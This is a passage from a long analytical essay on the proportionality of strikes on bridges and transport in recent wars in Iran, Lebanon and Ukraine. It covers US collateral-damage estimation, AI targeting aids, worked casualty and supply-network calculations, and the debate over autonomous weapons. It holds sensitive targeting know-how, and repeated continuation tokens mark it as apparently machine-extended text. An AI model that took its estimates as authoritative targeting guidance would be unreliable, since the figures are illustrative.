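When the fighting resumed in July, Trump threatened to destroy a bridge or power plant each time Iran shot at a ship. Iran's joint military command answered that it would attack oil, gas and electricity facilities across the region, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. In Just Security, Schmitt interpreted the American threat as a threat of reprisal and rejected it, partly because only the victim of a violation may take reprisals and the United States was not the victim of the attacks on ships.

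On the night of 16–17 July, American forces hit bridges in Hormozgan, the province on the northern side of the strait. CENTCOM's *U.S. Successfully Completes New Strikes in Iran* (2026), the US military's release for that night, lists "military logistics infrastructure" among the targets. Iran said the targets included six bridges, and its state media reported at least seven dead and 20 wounded, according to NPR's *U.S. strikes bridges in Iran; Tehran targets U.S. bases in the Gulf*. Within hours, there were reports of strikes on two more bridges and two tunnels.

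Most of the detailed military reasoning came from outsiders. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the strikes seemed designed to cut the port of Bandar Abbas off from the roads to central Iran, which could interrupt supplies of both military equipment and goods that civilians need. In DW's *US strikes on southern Iran infrastructure widen war* (2026), the analyst Shukria Bradoost said the United States was destroying whatever could help Iran rebuild, reposition or sustain its forces near the strait. The locations of the bridges, to the west, north and east of Bandar Abbas, support her explanation. This is a plausible military advantage from the strikes as a whole, but it doesn't establish what each bridge was carrying or how much longer Iranian forces would take to reach the coast without it.

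Cruise missiles hit a railway bridge in Iran's northern province of Golestan, on the line to Turkmenistan, a trade route to Central Asia, Russia and China. Iranian media reported no casualties and said the line was ready for traffic in less than 24 hours, according to The Times of Central Asia, which found no public American comment. However, an unnamed senior US official confirmed to Israel's Channel 12 that American missiles had struck two railway bridges in northern Iran, Israel National News reported. If the Iranian account is right, the strike caused little civilian harm and brought little military gain. But legally, proportionality depends on what the planners anticipated, and they may have anticipated a much longer closure.

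### Israel's strikes in Lebanon and Iran

Israel has usually been more willing to give reasons in public. On 13 March 2026 it bombed the Zrariyeh bridge over the Litani, which separates southern Lebanon from the rest of the country. Its military said that fighters from the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah were crossing there and had placed launchers nearby, but it provided no evidence, Reuters reported. Nine days later Defence Minister Israel Katz announced an order to destroy all the Litani bridges used for "terrorist activity", to stop fighters and weapons moving south, according to The Jerusalem Post. The order at least refers to how each bridge is used, but how anyone checked that use is not public.

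By 8 April Israel had struck nine bridges over the Litani and its tributary, leaving the Qasmieh bridge near Tyre as the only main crossing. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon* (2026) describes the effects. The UN's humanitarian office had estimated in March that the destruction was isolating more than 150,000 people. Officials in Tyre expected food to last a week if the Qasmieh bridge was destroyed. Dialysis patients had moved into one hospital for fear of losing access to it. Surgeons there were operating with hand drills because staff could not easily replace or repair their equipment.

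Israel destroyed the Qasmieh bridge on 16 April, hours before a ceasefire was announced, and gave no immediate justification. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that Israel should have expected extensive harm to tens of thousands of people, and that there was no apparent military advantage large enough to justify that harm. It did not declare the attack unlawful, but called for an investigation into whether the bridge was a military objective and, if so, whether the attack was disproportionate.

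Much of the harm came from the order of the strikes. While other bridges stand, losing one mainly means a longer drive for both ambulances and Hezbollah's trucks. Losing the last one stops most of that traffic. Just Security's point that striking the last power plant would add little military advantage therefore doesn't apply to river crossings. The last bridge may be both the most valuable military target and the one whose loss hurts civilians most. Anyone who assesses it with figures prepared for the first bridge will misjudge both the military advantage and the civilian harm.

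Analysts disagreed about how valuable the Litani bridges were. In Naharnet's *Why Israel is targeting bridges over Litani* (2026), one argued that Hezbollah's fighters already had their equipment with them and could wade across the shallow river. Another replied that heavy weapons have to be moved by vehicles, which need bridges. An analyst in The Jerusalem Post doubted that the strikes were militarily necessary, since Israel would otherwise have bombed the bridges long before. Analysts interviewed for This Is Beirut's *Israel Strikes Litani Bridges to Pressure Lebanese Government* (2026) saw the strikes partly as pressure on the Lebanese state, which would not count as a military advantage. The military value of the Qasmieh strike is also doubtful if its planners knew that a ceasefire was hours away, because the bridge's loss could then help Israel's forces only if the fighting resumed or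 Hezbollah used the pause to resupply.

Israel came closest to a full public explanation on 7 April, when it attacked railways and eight bridge segments in Iran. Its military first warned Iranians to stay away from trains and railway lines until nine that evening, according to Ynet's *Israel issues unusual warning urging Iranians to avoid trains nationwide*. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu then said the Revolutionary Guards were using the lines to move personnel, weapons, and raw materials for weapons. The military said it had used precise munitions and aerial surveillance to reduce harm to civilians, according to The Jerusalem Post. An Iranian official reported two dead and three injured at a railway bridge in Kashan, according to AFP's *Iran reports strikes on bridges, key highway and railways* (2026).

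This account covers the military use, the warning and the choice of weapons. However, the military gave one reason for all eight segments, which were spread over several cities. It did not say how many deaths it had expected despite the warning.

### Ukraine's attacks on the Kerch bridge

The Kerch bridge carries a road and a railway from Russia to occupied Crimea, and Ukraine has attacked it repeatedly. In October 2022 a truck bomb brought down part of the roadway and set fire to a fuel train. Russian authorities eventually put the death toll at five. In July 2023 naval drones damaged the road again and killed a couple, whose daughter survived. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, detonated explosives on the bridge's underwater supports before dawn and said that no civilians were harmed.

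Vasyl Maliuk, who then headed the SBU, called the Kerch bridge a wholly legitimate target because Russia was supplying its troops over it. President Zelensky had earlier said that it carried ammunition to the war every day. This is a stronger claim than the American one about the B1, because nobody doubts that the Kerch bridge was open or that Russia's army depended on it. But it too is a claim about whether the bridge was a military target, and Ukraine did not explain why the advantage in 2022 was worth the expected deaths of motorists, who were almost certain to be near a truck bomb on an open road. The June 2025 attack seems to have endangered far fewer people, but it also achieved less, and traffic resumed the same day.

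### What a machine could learn from these cases

Someone who wanted to train software on the cases, or to test it against them, would have roughly this to work with:

| Strike | Reason given | Harm reported | What the attacker published about civilian harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 bridge, Karaj | Supply route for missiles and drones, in use or planned | 8 dead, 95 wounded | No estimate |
| Hormozgan bridges | "Military logistics infrastructure" | At least 7 dead, 20 wounded | No estimate |
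| Litani bridges | Movement of Hezbollah fighters and weapons | Over 150,000 people isolated | No estimate |
| Iranian railways | Movement of weapons and personnel | 2 dead, 3 injured at Kashan | Warning and precautions, no estimate |
| Kerch bridge | Supply of Russian troops | 5 dead in 2022, 2 in 2023 | Claim of no civilian casualties in 2025 |

None of these attackers appears to have published a comparison of expected harm with anticipated advantage. A useful training example would need that comparison, or at least the two estimates behind it. Reported casualties cannot replace the estimate of harm, because the public record would be the same whether planners expected no deaths at Karaj or forty, even though those would have been very different decisions.

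The record also consists almost entirely of attacks that went ahead. If an officer decided not to strike a bridge because too many people depended on it, that decision is probably classified. Software trained only on completed strikes would have hardly any examples of targets that armies chose to spare.

Outside experts offer verdicts, but they disagree for several reasons at once. Two lawyers may differ over the B1 because one believes the story about the crates, counts only immediate harm, or would accept more deaths for the same military gain. A program that averaged their verdicts would mix a dispute about facts with disputes about law and values, so it could not identify which verdicts to revise when a new satellite image appeared.

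Courts give reasons for their decisions, but they have seldom ruled on whether attacks on transport were proportionate. In one well-known case, Bosnian Croat forces destroyed the Old Bridge at Mostar in 1993. Trial judges at the tribunal in The Hague found in 2013 that the bridge was a military target but that the harm to the town's Muslim civilians was disproportionate. In 2017 a majority on appeal reversed the convictions for wanton destruction based on this finding, because the bridge had been a military target, so even this attack cannot be clearly labelled proportionate or disproportionate.

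An army's own files could be better training data than public statements, because they may contain casualty estimates, legal advice and rejected targets. But software trained on those files would learn what the army's commanders had approved, including any unlawful strikes. A language model trained on enough public statements could write a fluent justification for bombing the B1 from either official's account, whether or not that account was true.

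The cases are more useful for testing than for training, because a tester can change one fact and check whether the assessment changes in the right direction. If eight other bridges still cross the Litani, both the expected harm and the military advantage from destroying the Qasmieh bridge should fall sharply. If the B1 is unfinished, the advantage should become less certain, and if the strike moves from a holiday morning to the middle of the night, the expected deaths should drop. Software that fails these tests is unfit to assess a bridge, but even software that passes could set the limit of acceptable harm in the wrong place. None of these governments has published a decision showing where it sets that limit.

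## Estimating the harm to civilians

The attackers in Iran, Lebanon and Ukraine published no estimates of civilian harm. Several armed forces do make such estimates, and enough of the American procedure is public to work out which harms from a strike on a bridge it would include and which it would leave out.

### From a danger radius to a casualty figure

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction for planning staffs, describes in detail how to estimate harm to civilians. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) cite a July 2024 edition in a course outline for analysts, so some details may have changed.

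The analyst begins with the collateral effects radius, which combines the reach of a weapon's blast and fragments with the distance by which the weapon is likely to miss. The analyst draws this radius around the target and looks for civilian objects inside it. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analysis ends. Otherwise the analyst moves up through as many as five levels, which restrict the attack more and more. For example, planners may have to use one particular guided bomb, or set its fuse so that it explodes underground or inside the target. Such restrictions protect people nearby but make the attack more likely to fail.

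People can still get hurt when the estimate is "low". At the first three levels, the radius ends where a person standing in the open has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. If 50 people stood just beyond it and each had a 5 per cent chance, on average two or three would suffer serious wounds that the estimate did not include.

Only the fifth level produces a number of casualties. Dual-use targets always go to this level, so a bridge would too. For each building that the weapon could affect, the analyst calculates:

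casualties = floor area × share affected × people per unit of area × casualty factor

The casualty factor is 0.25 for buildings that only the outer half of the radius reaches, and 1 for all others. Suppose a building in the first group has 10,000 square feet of floor space, half of it within the radius, and 4 people per 1,000 square feet by day. The affected half holds 20 people, so the estimate is 5 casualties. If there is one person per 1,000 square feet at night, the estimate falls to 1.25.

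This arithmetic is easy to automate, and American forces have software for it. Knowing how many people are there is harder. The Oak Ridge National Laboratory compiles population tables for each region, with separate values for day, night and occasional events. Analysts can replace these values with better local information.

The result is a count of casualties, not deaths. At a 2016 meeting that the ICRC organised with Laval University in Quebec, some experts pointed out that these methods do not distinguish between types of injury. Gillard argues that severe burns should weigh more in the proportionality assessment than light bruises, so someone would have to add information about the severity of injuries afterwards.

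A commander uses the figure, together with any casualty limit in force, to work out who must approve the attack. The figure does not settle whether the harm would be excessive. France's joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), likewise describes its method as a decision-support tool, not a restrictive framework.

### The people on the span

The method suits buildings better than bridges, because most people on a bridge are only passing through. The Joint Chiefs of Staff exclude "cars passing on roads" and pedestrians from the estimate unless analysts can predict their presence with reasonable certainty. Rush-hour traffic counts if intelligence makes it predictable. So the estimate for a busy bridge could be dozens of casualties or none, depending on whether anyone has studied the traffic.

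The tables' value for occasional events could have covered a holiday crowd like the picnickers near the B1 bridge.

The method also assumes that the weapon works as designed, and it leaves out secondary explosions because analysts cannot predict them consistently. That omission is a serious gap for supply routes. An attacker may want to strike just as ammunition trucks are crossing, and exploding cargo can kill people well outside the bomb's own radius.

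Estimates also go out of date. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call them "perishable", but allow analysts to use images up to 90 days old, or 180 days old with a waiver if nothing suggests that the civilian objects nearby have changed.

Comparing the estimates with what happened shows how accurate they are. Defense Daily quoted an argument for recalibrating the American method if it is systematically wrong in either direction. If it overstates casualties, commanders needlessly give up lawful attacks, and if it understates them, commanders approve attacks they might have rejected. According to Defense Daily, the Pentagon says that the process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method with analysis of past strikes. Statistical software could help a great deal with recalibration, but only if somebody reliably counts the civilian dead after each attack, which is difficult from the air.

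### What AI tools add

The available AI tools mostly help establish who is near a target. The American company Palantir demonstrated two in 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. Palantir's Collateral Concern Check searches a circle around a proposed target for places such as schools, hospitals and housing. Users choose the radius and the sources, but the search always includes the American no-strike list, a register of protected sites. Because that list can be out of date, Palantir proposes adding phone locations, recent photographs and social media posts.

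The US Air Force already uses Palantir's other tool, Target Workbench. Its optional AI features can scan reports, images and video for signs of civilians, including people only passing through. A targeting officer confirms or rejects each detection.

Software could improve estimates of civilian harm for bridges, since the 2015 method could leave out people passing through. It can process far more video than analysts can watch, and a few weeks of vehicle counts would show how traffic varies by hour. But a seller's demonstration doesn't establish how accurate the software is. The software may also undercount people, because those under a roof or without a phone are harder to detect. When it detects no one, an analyst still has to ask whether the bridge was empty or the view was poor.

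David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations over Afghanistan, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he embraces such tools but would not use them in a war with China, where he expects thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day. He said the tools are "just not applicable" to cutting the enemy's lines of communication. Part of his reasoning is that important targets, such as a commander in a buried bunker, would have no civilians around them. That is plausible for a bunker but not for most road bridges. Planners assessing thousands of targets a day probably need the software more, though they also have less time to check its output. *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), a study of six conflict zones for the Norwegian Refugee Council, found that AI-assisted systems already generate targets faster than people can validate them.

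A search within a circle around a bridge can also miss places that people cross the bridge to reach. If the town's only hospital is twenty kilometres away, the search will not find it, although the patients trying to reach it may be most at risk.

### Which later deaths count

A damaged bridge can leave pharmacies without stock and keep repair crews from reaching a broken water pump. McAvoy and colleagues describe a similar sequence in which a power failure stops water treatment, refrigeration, telephones and banks.

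Gillard sets out a test for which of these reverberating effects belong in the proportionality assessment. The harm must be of a kind the Protocol lists, and it must not be harm that would occur without the attack. A reasonable person in the attacker's position must have been able to foresee it. Harm caused by someone else's conduct does not count unless it results from the attack's physical effects. Gillard sees no limit on how far from the attack or how long after it the harm occurs, or on how many steps connect them. The Protocol requires the military advantage, but not the harm, to be "direct".

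The ICRC takes much the same view, and the International Law Association's study group also agreed that attackers must count indirect harm they can reasonably foresee. The experts who wrote a manual on air and missile warfare could not agree on whether, or how far, such effects count. Morais Figueiredo (2026), in *Strengthening the protection of civilian infrastructure in armed conflict*, sees a growing consensus for counting them but notes that state practice is neither fully transparent nor consistent. States that endorsed a 2022 political declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas have committed to considering foreseeable indirect effects when planning operations there. The Pentagon's manual is narrower because it makes an exception for "remote harms".

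On Gillard's reading, a possible death is not excluded from the assessment merely because it is unlikely, but it receives less weight. This is easy to program, because software can multiply each possible harm by its probability. A rule that excludes "remote" harm is harder to program, because somebody must decide how many days or causal steps make a harm remote.

Gillard allows planners to consider repairs that they can reasonably foresee, but warns that war is usually too unpredictable for planned repairs to carry much weight, even when the attacker intends to capture the area and do the work itself. Gillard gives almost no weight to relief from aid agencies, and finds it perverse to justify more harm on the expectation that humanitarians will deal with the consequences.

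Better prediction also increases the harm an attacker must count. Morais Figueiredo argues that what is foreseeable changes with technology and with the lessons of earlier wars. Gillard holds that an attacker must use any information it has, even information the law did not require it to obtain. So if an army's model predicts deaths from a closed bridge, the army can't call those deaths unforeseeable.

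### Predicting what happens without the bridge

Civilian planners already use models of connected systems. In *Deciding under algorithms*, an article on the ICRC's blog, Geairon describes how energy companies predict how one failure leads to others, and how disaster planners simulate the human consequences of damaged infrastructure. Applied to an electrical substation, such a model could estimate which districts would lose power, for how long, and what would happen to their water supply and hospitals. Geairon reports that machine-learning tools now project both the direct and indirect effects of military strikes, but that their military use remains largely undocumented in public. According to Morais Figueiredo, the classified estimation methods are generally understood to cover mainly direct effects. It is therefore hard to tell whether any army has used such a model to assess an attack on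 a bridge.

Some of these predictions would be more reliable than others. Finding the next-best road for an ambulance is a routine calculation if the map is current. How long a hospital's food and medicine will last depends on stocks that the attacker may not know about. Repair time is an engineer's guess, which could be badly wrong if spare steel is unavailable or the attacker returns. The effect of the delay on patients is probably the hardest to predict, because it depends on what is wrong with them and what the ambulance crew can do on the way.

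The systems also affect one another. If the ambulances' detour shares a road with the army's other supply route, the trucks that used to cross the bridge will now be in the ambulances' way. A model that handled civilian and military traffic separately would leave out this effect. Models also have to include damage from earlier strikes, as the destruction of one bridge after another over the Litani showed.

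Geairon warns that data from war zones often leave out informal routes, improvised repairs and other ways people adapt, so an analysis can miss serious but delayed harm. These gaps can make a forecast of deaths too high or too low, and either forecast would look equally precise on a commander's screen. If local people start carrying patients across the river by boat, a model that omits the boats will predict too many deaths. If aid convoys reach a village by an unmapped track that depends on the bridge, it will predict too few.

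### Whether losing the bridge counts in itself

Gillard reports general agreement that if civilians die or are injured because an attack deprives them of a dual-use object's civilian function, that harm counts in the proportionality assessment, as does any resulting damage to other civilian objects. The dispute is over whether other losses count too, such as a town's loss of access to school, work, markets and relatives across a river.

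The argument for leaving these losses out starts from the Protocol's list of harms, which includes death, injury and damage to civilian objects, but not damage to a bridge that is a military objective. The ICRC's report on the Quebec meeting attributes this view to the military lawyers W. Hays Parks and Ian Henderson. Gillard, who takes a broad view of indirect deaths, also finds no legal basis for counting the other effects of losing a dual-use object. Similarly, under the Pentagon's manual, attackers need not consider "mere inconveniences or temporary disruptions to civilian life".

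The ICRC takes the opposite view, that an attacker must consider the effect on the civilian use of a bridge or power station. The report cites many scholars who agree, including Christopher Greenwood, Marco Sassòli and Lindsey Cameron, and Schmitt writing with Eric Widmar. Expert manuals on cyber operations and on air and missile warfare also support this view. The main argument is that the narrower view could let an attacker ignore a very important civilian function because of a fairly minor military use. If an army put a communications post in a village's only school, for example, the attacker would not have to consider the children's lost education.

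The report also cites the trial judgment on the Old Bridge at Mostar. The judges considered that residents of the Muslim enclave could no longer get food and medical supplies, and that the loss of the bridge had a very significant psychological impact on the town's Muslims. Supporters of the narrower view could accept some of the first point, since people without food or medicine may die. The psychological impact is much harder to fit into their list. The reversal on appeal makes the case weak support for either side.

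The narrower view fits the wording of the Protocol better, while the ICRC's fits the purpose of protecting civilians. In practice, they differ less over a bridge to the only hospital than over a bridge used mainly by commuters, because losing access to a hospital soon causes deaths that count under both. Gillard also notes that other rules protect civilian functions, including the duty to take constant care to spare civilians, and that armies may require senior approval for targets with important civilian uses.

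Experts also disagree about which harms to survivors count. Gillard would count disease as well as injury, but a few experts at the Quebec meeting would count illness only for the risk of death it brings. The experts at the meeting agreed that ordinary stress and fear do not count, but disagreed about post-traumatic stress disorder. On the narrowest view, a patient whom the detour leaves permanently disabled might not count at all if the cause was an untreated illness rather than a wound.

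Somebody has to tell the program which harms to count, and better data cannot settle that choice. If the program reports only expected deaths, its developers have already chosen a narrow definition of harm, perhaps without realising that this was a legal choice. A better design would report deaths, injuries, illness and lost access to services separately, so that each state could apply its own reading of the law and a reviewer could see which harms the state had left out.

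### Expected deaths at the invented bridge

In the worked example, suppose that planners expect the attack to kill 2 people on the span at night or 15 in the morning, when traffic is heavier. They also know that 10 emergency transfers a day would face a 90-minute detour for 60 days. If the delay adds 1 percentage point to each patient's risk of death, the expected number of indirect deaths is:

10 transfers a day × 0.01 × 60 days = 6 deaths

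The total is then 8 at night and 21 in the morning. The 1 per cent is an assumption, and other values are easy to defend.

| Added risk per transfer | Indirect deaths | Total, night strike | Total, morning strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3 | 5 | 18 |
| 1% | 6 | 8 | 21 |
| 3% | 18 | 20 | 33 |

At a risk of 1 per cent, a night strike causes 8 deaths, 6 of them away from the bridge. An estimate limited to the weapon's own effects would include only the other 2. The total also ranges from 5 to 20, depending on a medical assumption that can't be checked with cameras or traffic counts.

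Six deaths is the expected number for 600 transfers, and even if the 1 per cent estimate were exactly right, chance could easily produce 3 or 10. It would also be difficult to learn the true risk from the outcome, because some of the 600 patients would have died even with the bridge intact, and nobody could say for certain which deaths the detour had caused.

The 6 expected deaths are the sum of 600 small risks, so the figure already accounts for how unlikely each death is. A planner who gave these deaths less weight than those on the span because they were less certain would be discounting them twice for uncertainty.

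Each extra ten days of repair adds one expected death, so a month's delay would add three. If the defenders opened a ferry for ambulances after 20 days, the indirect deaths would fall from six to two, but on Gillard's reading the attacker usually could not give that possibility much weight.

The formula assumes that people keep calling ambulances. If half of them gave up because the journey had become too long, there would be 5 transfers a day and the formula would give 3 deaths. The actual number might be higher because people would die at home. Software that monitored only ambulance traffic could report that the harm was falling while it was getting worse.

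In every row of the table, striking at night instead of in the morning reduces expected deaths by 13, because the hour of the attack does not affect the number of indirect deaths.

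## Estimating the military advantage

Waiting until night would reduce expected deaths at the hypothetical bridge by 13. If the wait is twelve hours and the trucks cross at a steady rate, it would also let another 150 tonnes of military supplies across. How much that would harm the attacker depends on the military advantage, and estimating it requires a different kind of knowledge, about the two armies and what each intends to do next.

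### What counts as "concrete and direct"

To classify the bridge as a military objective, the attacker only had to show that destroying it would bring a definite advantage. To judge proportionality, the attacker also has to estimate how large that advantage is. Under the Protocol, only a "concrete and direct" advantage counts, which the ICRC interprets as one that is substantial and relatively close, not speculative or hypothetical. The legal scholar Yoram Dinstein requires it to be "perceptible, particular and real". The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol further limits what an advantage can consist of, accepting only "ground gained and … annihilating or weakening the enemy armed forces". The philosopher Zając (2023), who quotes both Dinstein and the commentary in a paper on autonomous weapons, infers that advantage is measured in territory and in the enemy's losses of soldiers and equipment.

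A supply bridge does not quite fit this scheme, because destroying it gains no ground and may not hurt any soldiers. But a shortage of shells and fuel can weaken a force within days, which seems close enough to count as a direct advantage. The chance that shortages will eventually lead the enemy's government to negotiate is too remote, and that benefit is political rather than military. Cases in between are harder, such as the chance that a badly supplied force will abandon a town. That advantage is more concrete if the attacker has troops ready to advance on the town.

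Lawyers also disagree about whether the attacker's safety is part of the military advantage. A crew that bombs the bridge from high altitude runs less risk but may hit more houses. Some commentators count the crew's survival as military advantage, so it can help to justify the extra civilian deaths. In *Out of the Loop*, an article opposing a ban on autonomous weapons, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) take what they call the more generally accepted position. They treat the safety of the attacker's forces as a matter of precautions rather than advantage, and consider it when deciding which methods of attack are feasible. Sending a drone removes the risk to the crew, but they note a further dispute over whether the weapon system's survival is a military advantage.

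### What a road network can carry

Analysts can calculate part of the advantage from attacking transport. They can draw a road or rail system as a network of points, such as depots and junctions, joined by links, and assign each link the number of tonnes it can carry in a day. A "cut" is any set of links whose loss would separate the depots from the front. Everything the enemy sends from the depots to the front has to pass through every cut, so the system can deliver no more per day than the cut with the smallest total capacity can carry. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the enemy can reach this limit by routing traffic well.

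The idea has a military origin. In 1955 the mathematician T. E. Harris and the retired general F. S. Ross wrote a secret study for RAND, an American research institute, on the capacity of the railways between the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. They called the narrowest cut the bottleneck. Their problem led two other RAND mathematicians, Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson, to the max-flow min-cut theorem. An ordinary computer can find the bottleneck of a large network, then recalculate it with one bridge removed.

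With the invented bridge intact, the two routes together can carry 550 tonnes of military supplies a day, and the force needs 400. Losing the bridge cuts capacity by 300 tonnes, to 250. Half of the lost capacity was spare, so the force is left 150 tonnes short each day.

The answer would change if there were a tighter bottleneck elsewhere. Suppose both routes led into a single tunnel that could carry only 250 tonnes a day. The force would already be 150 tonnes short with the bridge standing, and destroying the bridge would make no difference. A planner who looked only at bridge traffic would miss this, but a network model that included the tunnel would show it.

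How long the shortage lasts matters more than its daily size:

total shortfall = 150 tonnes a day × days until military traffic recovers

If the enemy has to wait 60 days for the bridge to be repaired, the supply shortfall totals 9,000 tonnes. But many armies have floating bridges for this situation. If after 5 days engineers open one that can carry the missing supplies, the shortfall is only 750 tonnes.

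If the army keeps the floating bridge for itself, the town's ambulances still have to take the detour for 60 days. The expected indirect deaths therefore stay the same, while the military shortfall falls to a twelfth of the original. Using the 60-day repair time to estimate both civilian harm and military advantage would greatly overstate what the attacker gains.

Planners will seldom know which case they face. Suppose they think there is an 80 per cent chance of a floating bridge after 5 days and a 20 per cent chance of none at all. The expected shortfall is then:

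0.8 × 750 + 0.2 × 9,000 = 2,400 tonnes

Three quarters of the 2,400-tonne estimate comes from the less likely case, and the most likely outcome is less than a third of the estimate. A commander who saw only that number could easily misunderstand it. It is also unclear how much of the estimate the law would let the attacker count, because an advantage with only a one in five chance might be speculative, and the law sets no minimum probability.

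Errors in these inputs can be very large. If Iran's account of the railway bridge in Golestan is accurate, the line was ready for traffic within a day, so a model that assumed two months of repairs would have overestimated the repair time by a factor of about 60. The need for 400 tonnes is also an estimate. A force can ration fuel or draw on its stores, and one with 750 tonnes of the right supplies on its own side of the river could avoid a shortage for the first five days.

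### One strike or the whole attack

Suppose that the attacker plans to destroy the other route as well. The same arithmetic gives:

| Destroyed | Capacity left (tonnes a day) | Shortfall (tonnes a day) |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge | 250 | 150 |
| The other route | 300 | 100 |
| Both | 0 | 400 |

Destroying only one crossing causes a shortfall of 150 tonnes, and destroying only the other causes a shortfall of 100 tonnes. Destroying both causes a shortfall of 400 tonnes. The extra 150 tonnes come from the combination, so a planner has to know whether the law allows the attacker to count them.

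Ten states, including Britain, France, Germany and Australia, have taken the position that military advantage should be assessed for the attack as a whole. Australia's declaration on the Protocol, as recorded in the Dutch government's treaty database, the Verdragenbank, defines it as the advantage the attacker anticipates from the attack "considered as a whole and not only from isolated or particular parts". The Pentagon's manual takes a similar position. The statute of the International Criminal Court refers to the "overall" military advantage, though it also requires the harm to be "clearly" excessive before there is a crime.

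The ICRC accepts that planners may assess coordinated strikes together but insists that the attack must be a finite event with defined limits. Otherwise, an attacker could call the entire war one attack, and almost any bridge could then contribute to an enormous advantage. In the ICRC's example, a group of loitering munitions is sent against radars as part of an attack on the enemy's air-defence system. When planners assess the advantage of destroying each radar, they may consider what the combined attack is meant to achieve. If the strikes are not related in this way, each must be justified by its own advantage.

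On that test, destroying both routes to the same force on one night looks like a single attack. The July strikes on the bridges around Bandar Abbas might also count as one, if their purpose was to isolate the port from the rest of Iran. A three-month campaign against a country's railways almost certainly would not.

If an attacker counts the military advantage of an attack as a whole, it should also count the civilian harm of the whole attack, as Jeroen van den Boogaard, a Dutch scholar of military law, argues in *Proportionality and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2016). He imagines a swarm of drones attacking moving targets in a city. Each strike is proportionate on its own, but together they start fires and cut off every escape route for civilians. Strikes at the river could combine in a similar way. If the ambulances' detour uses the other route, destroying both routes would double the number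 of targets and leave the town with no road to its hospital.

Some strikes are worth less in combination. If a road crosses two rivers, destroying either bridge stops through traffic, and destroying the second adds nothing until the enemy has restored the first. Van den Boogaard similarly points out that one autonomous weapon's success can reduce the advantage left for the others. A drone without data on the other strikes would overvalue its own target. Software that tracked every strike could handle both kinds of interaction, probably more consistently than a tired staff officer. But it would need prompt damage reports, and someone would have to specify which strikes belonged to the same attack.

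### Why the plan matters

The network model produces a number of tonnes. The value of those tonnes depends on what the attacker means to do with the shortage.

Suppose the floating bridge opens after 5 days and carries as much as the old one. If the attacker's offensive begins on day 3, the defending force will be 450 tonnes short and perhaps already rationing shells. If the offensive begins on day 30, the bombing may have achieved nothing useful. From day 5 the two crossings could again carry 550 tonnes a day, 150 more than the force needs, so the force could make up the missing 750 tonnes by day 10. The bombing and the civilian harm are the same in both cases, but the military advantage depends on when the offensive begins, which a weapon's sensors cannot observe.

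The plan could even make the bridge more valuable to the attacker intact, because a commander who expects to reach the river within a week may need it for the army's own trucks. A plan can also make a target more important to destroy. In Zając's example, one enemy tank may seem unimportant until it blocks the road that a major offensive is about to use. The tank would have remained unimportant if the commander had chosen another road.

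Schmitt and Thurnher conclude that military advantage always depends on context. In their examples, an attack on a command post that is expected to kill five civilians brings a greater advantage early in the conflict than when the enemy is in disarray and close to defeat, and destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops brings a greater advantage than destroying one far behind the lines. They thought it unlikely that machines would soon make robust assessments of military advantage on their own.

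The military advantage of an attack changes constantly with the commander's plans and with what both sides do. Marco Sassòli, a Swiss scholar of the law of armed conflict, considers this the most serious legal argument against weapons that remain fully autonomous for long periods. In his contribution to *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014), the ICRC's report on an expert meeting, he argues that robots could have many advantages over soldiers. He would welcome an agreed formula for proportionality, and could even imagine a robot assessing the risk to civilians if there were objective formulas for it. But he argues that even a perfectly programmed machine would need continual updates about the military advantage, except where any effect on civilians would be negligible. Better reasoning alone would not remove that need.

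Van den Boogaard adds that military advantage has to be assessed at several levels of command. An autonomous weapon operates at the tactical level, where he expects algorithms may become reliable at identifying what a strike would gain. Commanders at higher headquarters know a strike's value to the larger operation or to the war. He would keep humans in charge of decisions at those higher levels because the decisions involve strategic and political factors.

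A purely political gain is not a military advantage, but political knowledge can still affect the estimate. An imminent ceasefire, as in the case of the Qasmieh bridge, changes how long the military advantage could last.

### Giving the plan to the machine

The usual reply is that an army can give the machine the information it needs. Schmitt and Thurnher propose that commanders set limits on civilian harm before launch, or change them remotely while the weapon is searching. They also expect later systems to adjust the limits themselves, for example by allowing more harm when the weapon finds a concentration of tanks, or when a tank is driving towards the front. A person would have decided beforehand how such facts should affect the target's value. For a bridge, the instruction might be to treat its destruction as highly valuable until the offensive starts and of very little value afterwards.

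Van den Boogaard also considers continuous data updates between the weapon and its headquarters. But he points out that the enemy can jam or hack the link, and that this vulnerability is one reason armies want autonomous weapons. Updates are therefore least dependable in the conditions where autonomy is most useful. Loading the plan before launch avoids the need for a link on a short flight, but during a patrol lasting many hours the plan might change, leaving the weapon with an outdated version. Armies would also be reluctant to store the date and route of an offensive in a drone that the enemy might recover, though they could load only the resulting instruction about the bridge.

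Another reply is that many human attackers don't know the plan either. Zając observes that a sergeant or tank commander rarely understands how destroying one target serves the wider campaign, and usually acts to protect the unit, wear down the enemy or take a position. Schmitt and Thurnher add that when an attack is unplanned, the pilot or the commander on the ground often makes the proportionality assessment. They argue that the law requires people to be reasonable and should not require machines to be perfect. In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, Jensen (2020) reads the rules on precautions as prescribing an analysis that autonomous systems may eventually carry out at least as well as people.

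This is a fair answer for a tank that is shooting at someone, because the tank's immediate value is visible on the spot. It is weaker for a supply bridge behind the lines, because an attack on one normally leaves time for planning, and the system should therefore be compared with a headquarters staff that knows about the offensive. Reasonable people might disagree over whether a shortage of 450 tonnes on day 3 is worth a certain number of deaths, but a system that doesn't know the plan can make a more basic error. If it cannot tell day 3 from day 30, it may count a large advantage where there is none.

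How much the objection matters also depends on how the drone is used. A drone sent to a bridge that a commander has already chosen doesn't have to estimate the military advantage. Zając thinks people can sometimes assess the advantage hours or even days before a strike without making the assessment less valid. That is plausible for a fixed bridge on a stable front. A drone that patrols the river for any bridge carrying armoured vehicles is much harder to justify, because the ICRC's requirement that every possible strike be lawful would apply even to a strike on the least valuable bridge in the area.

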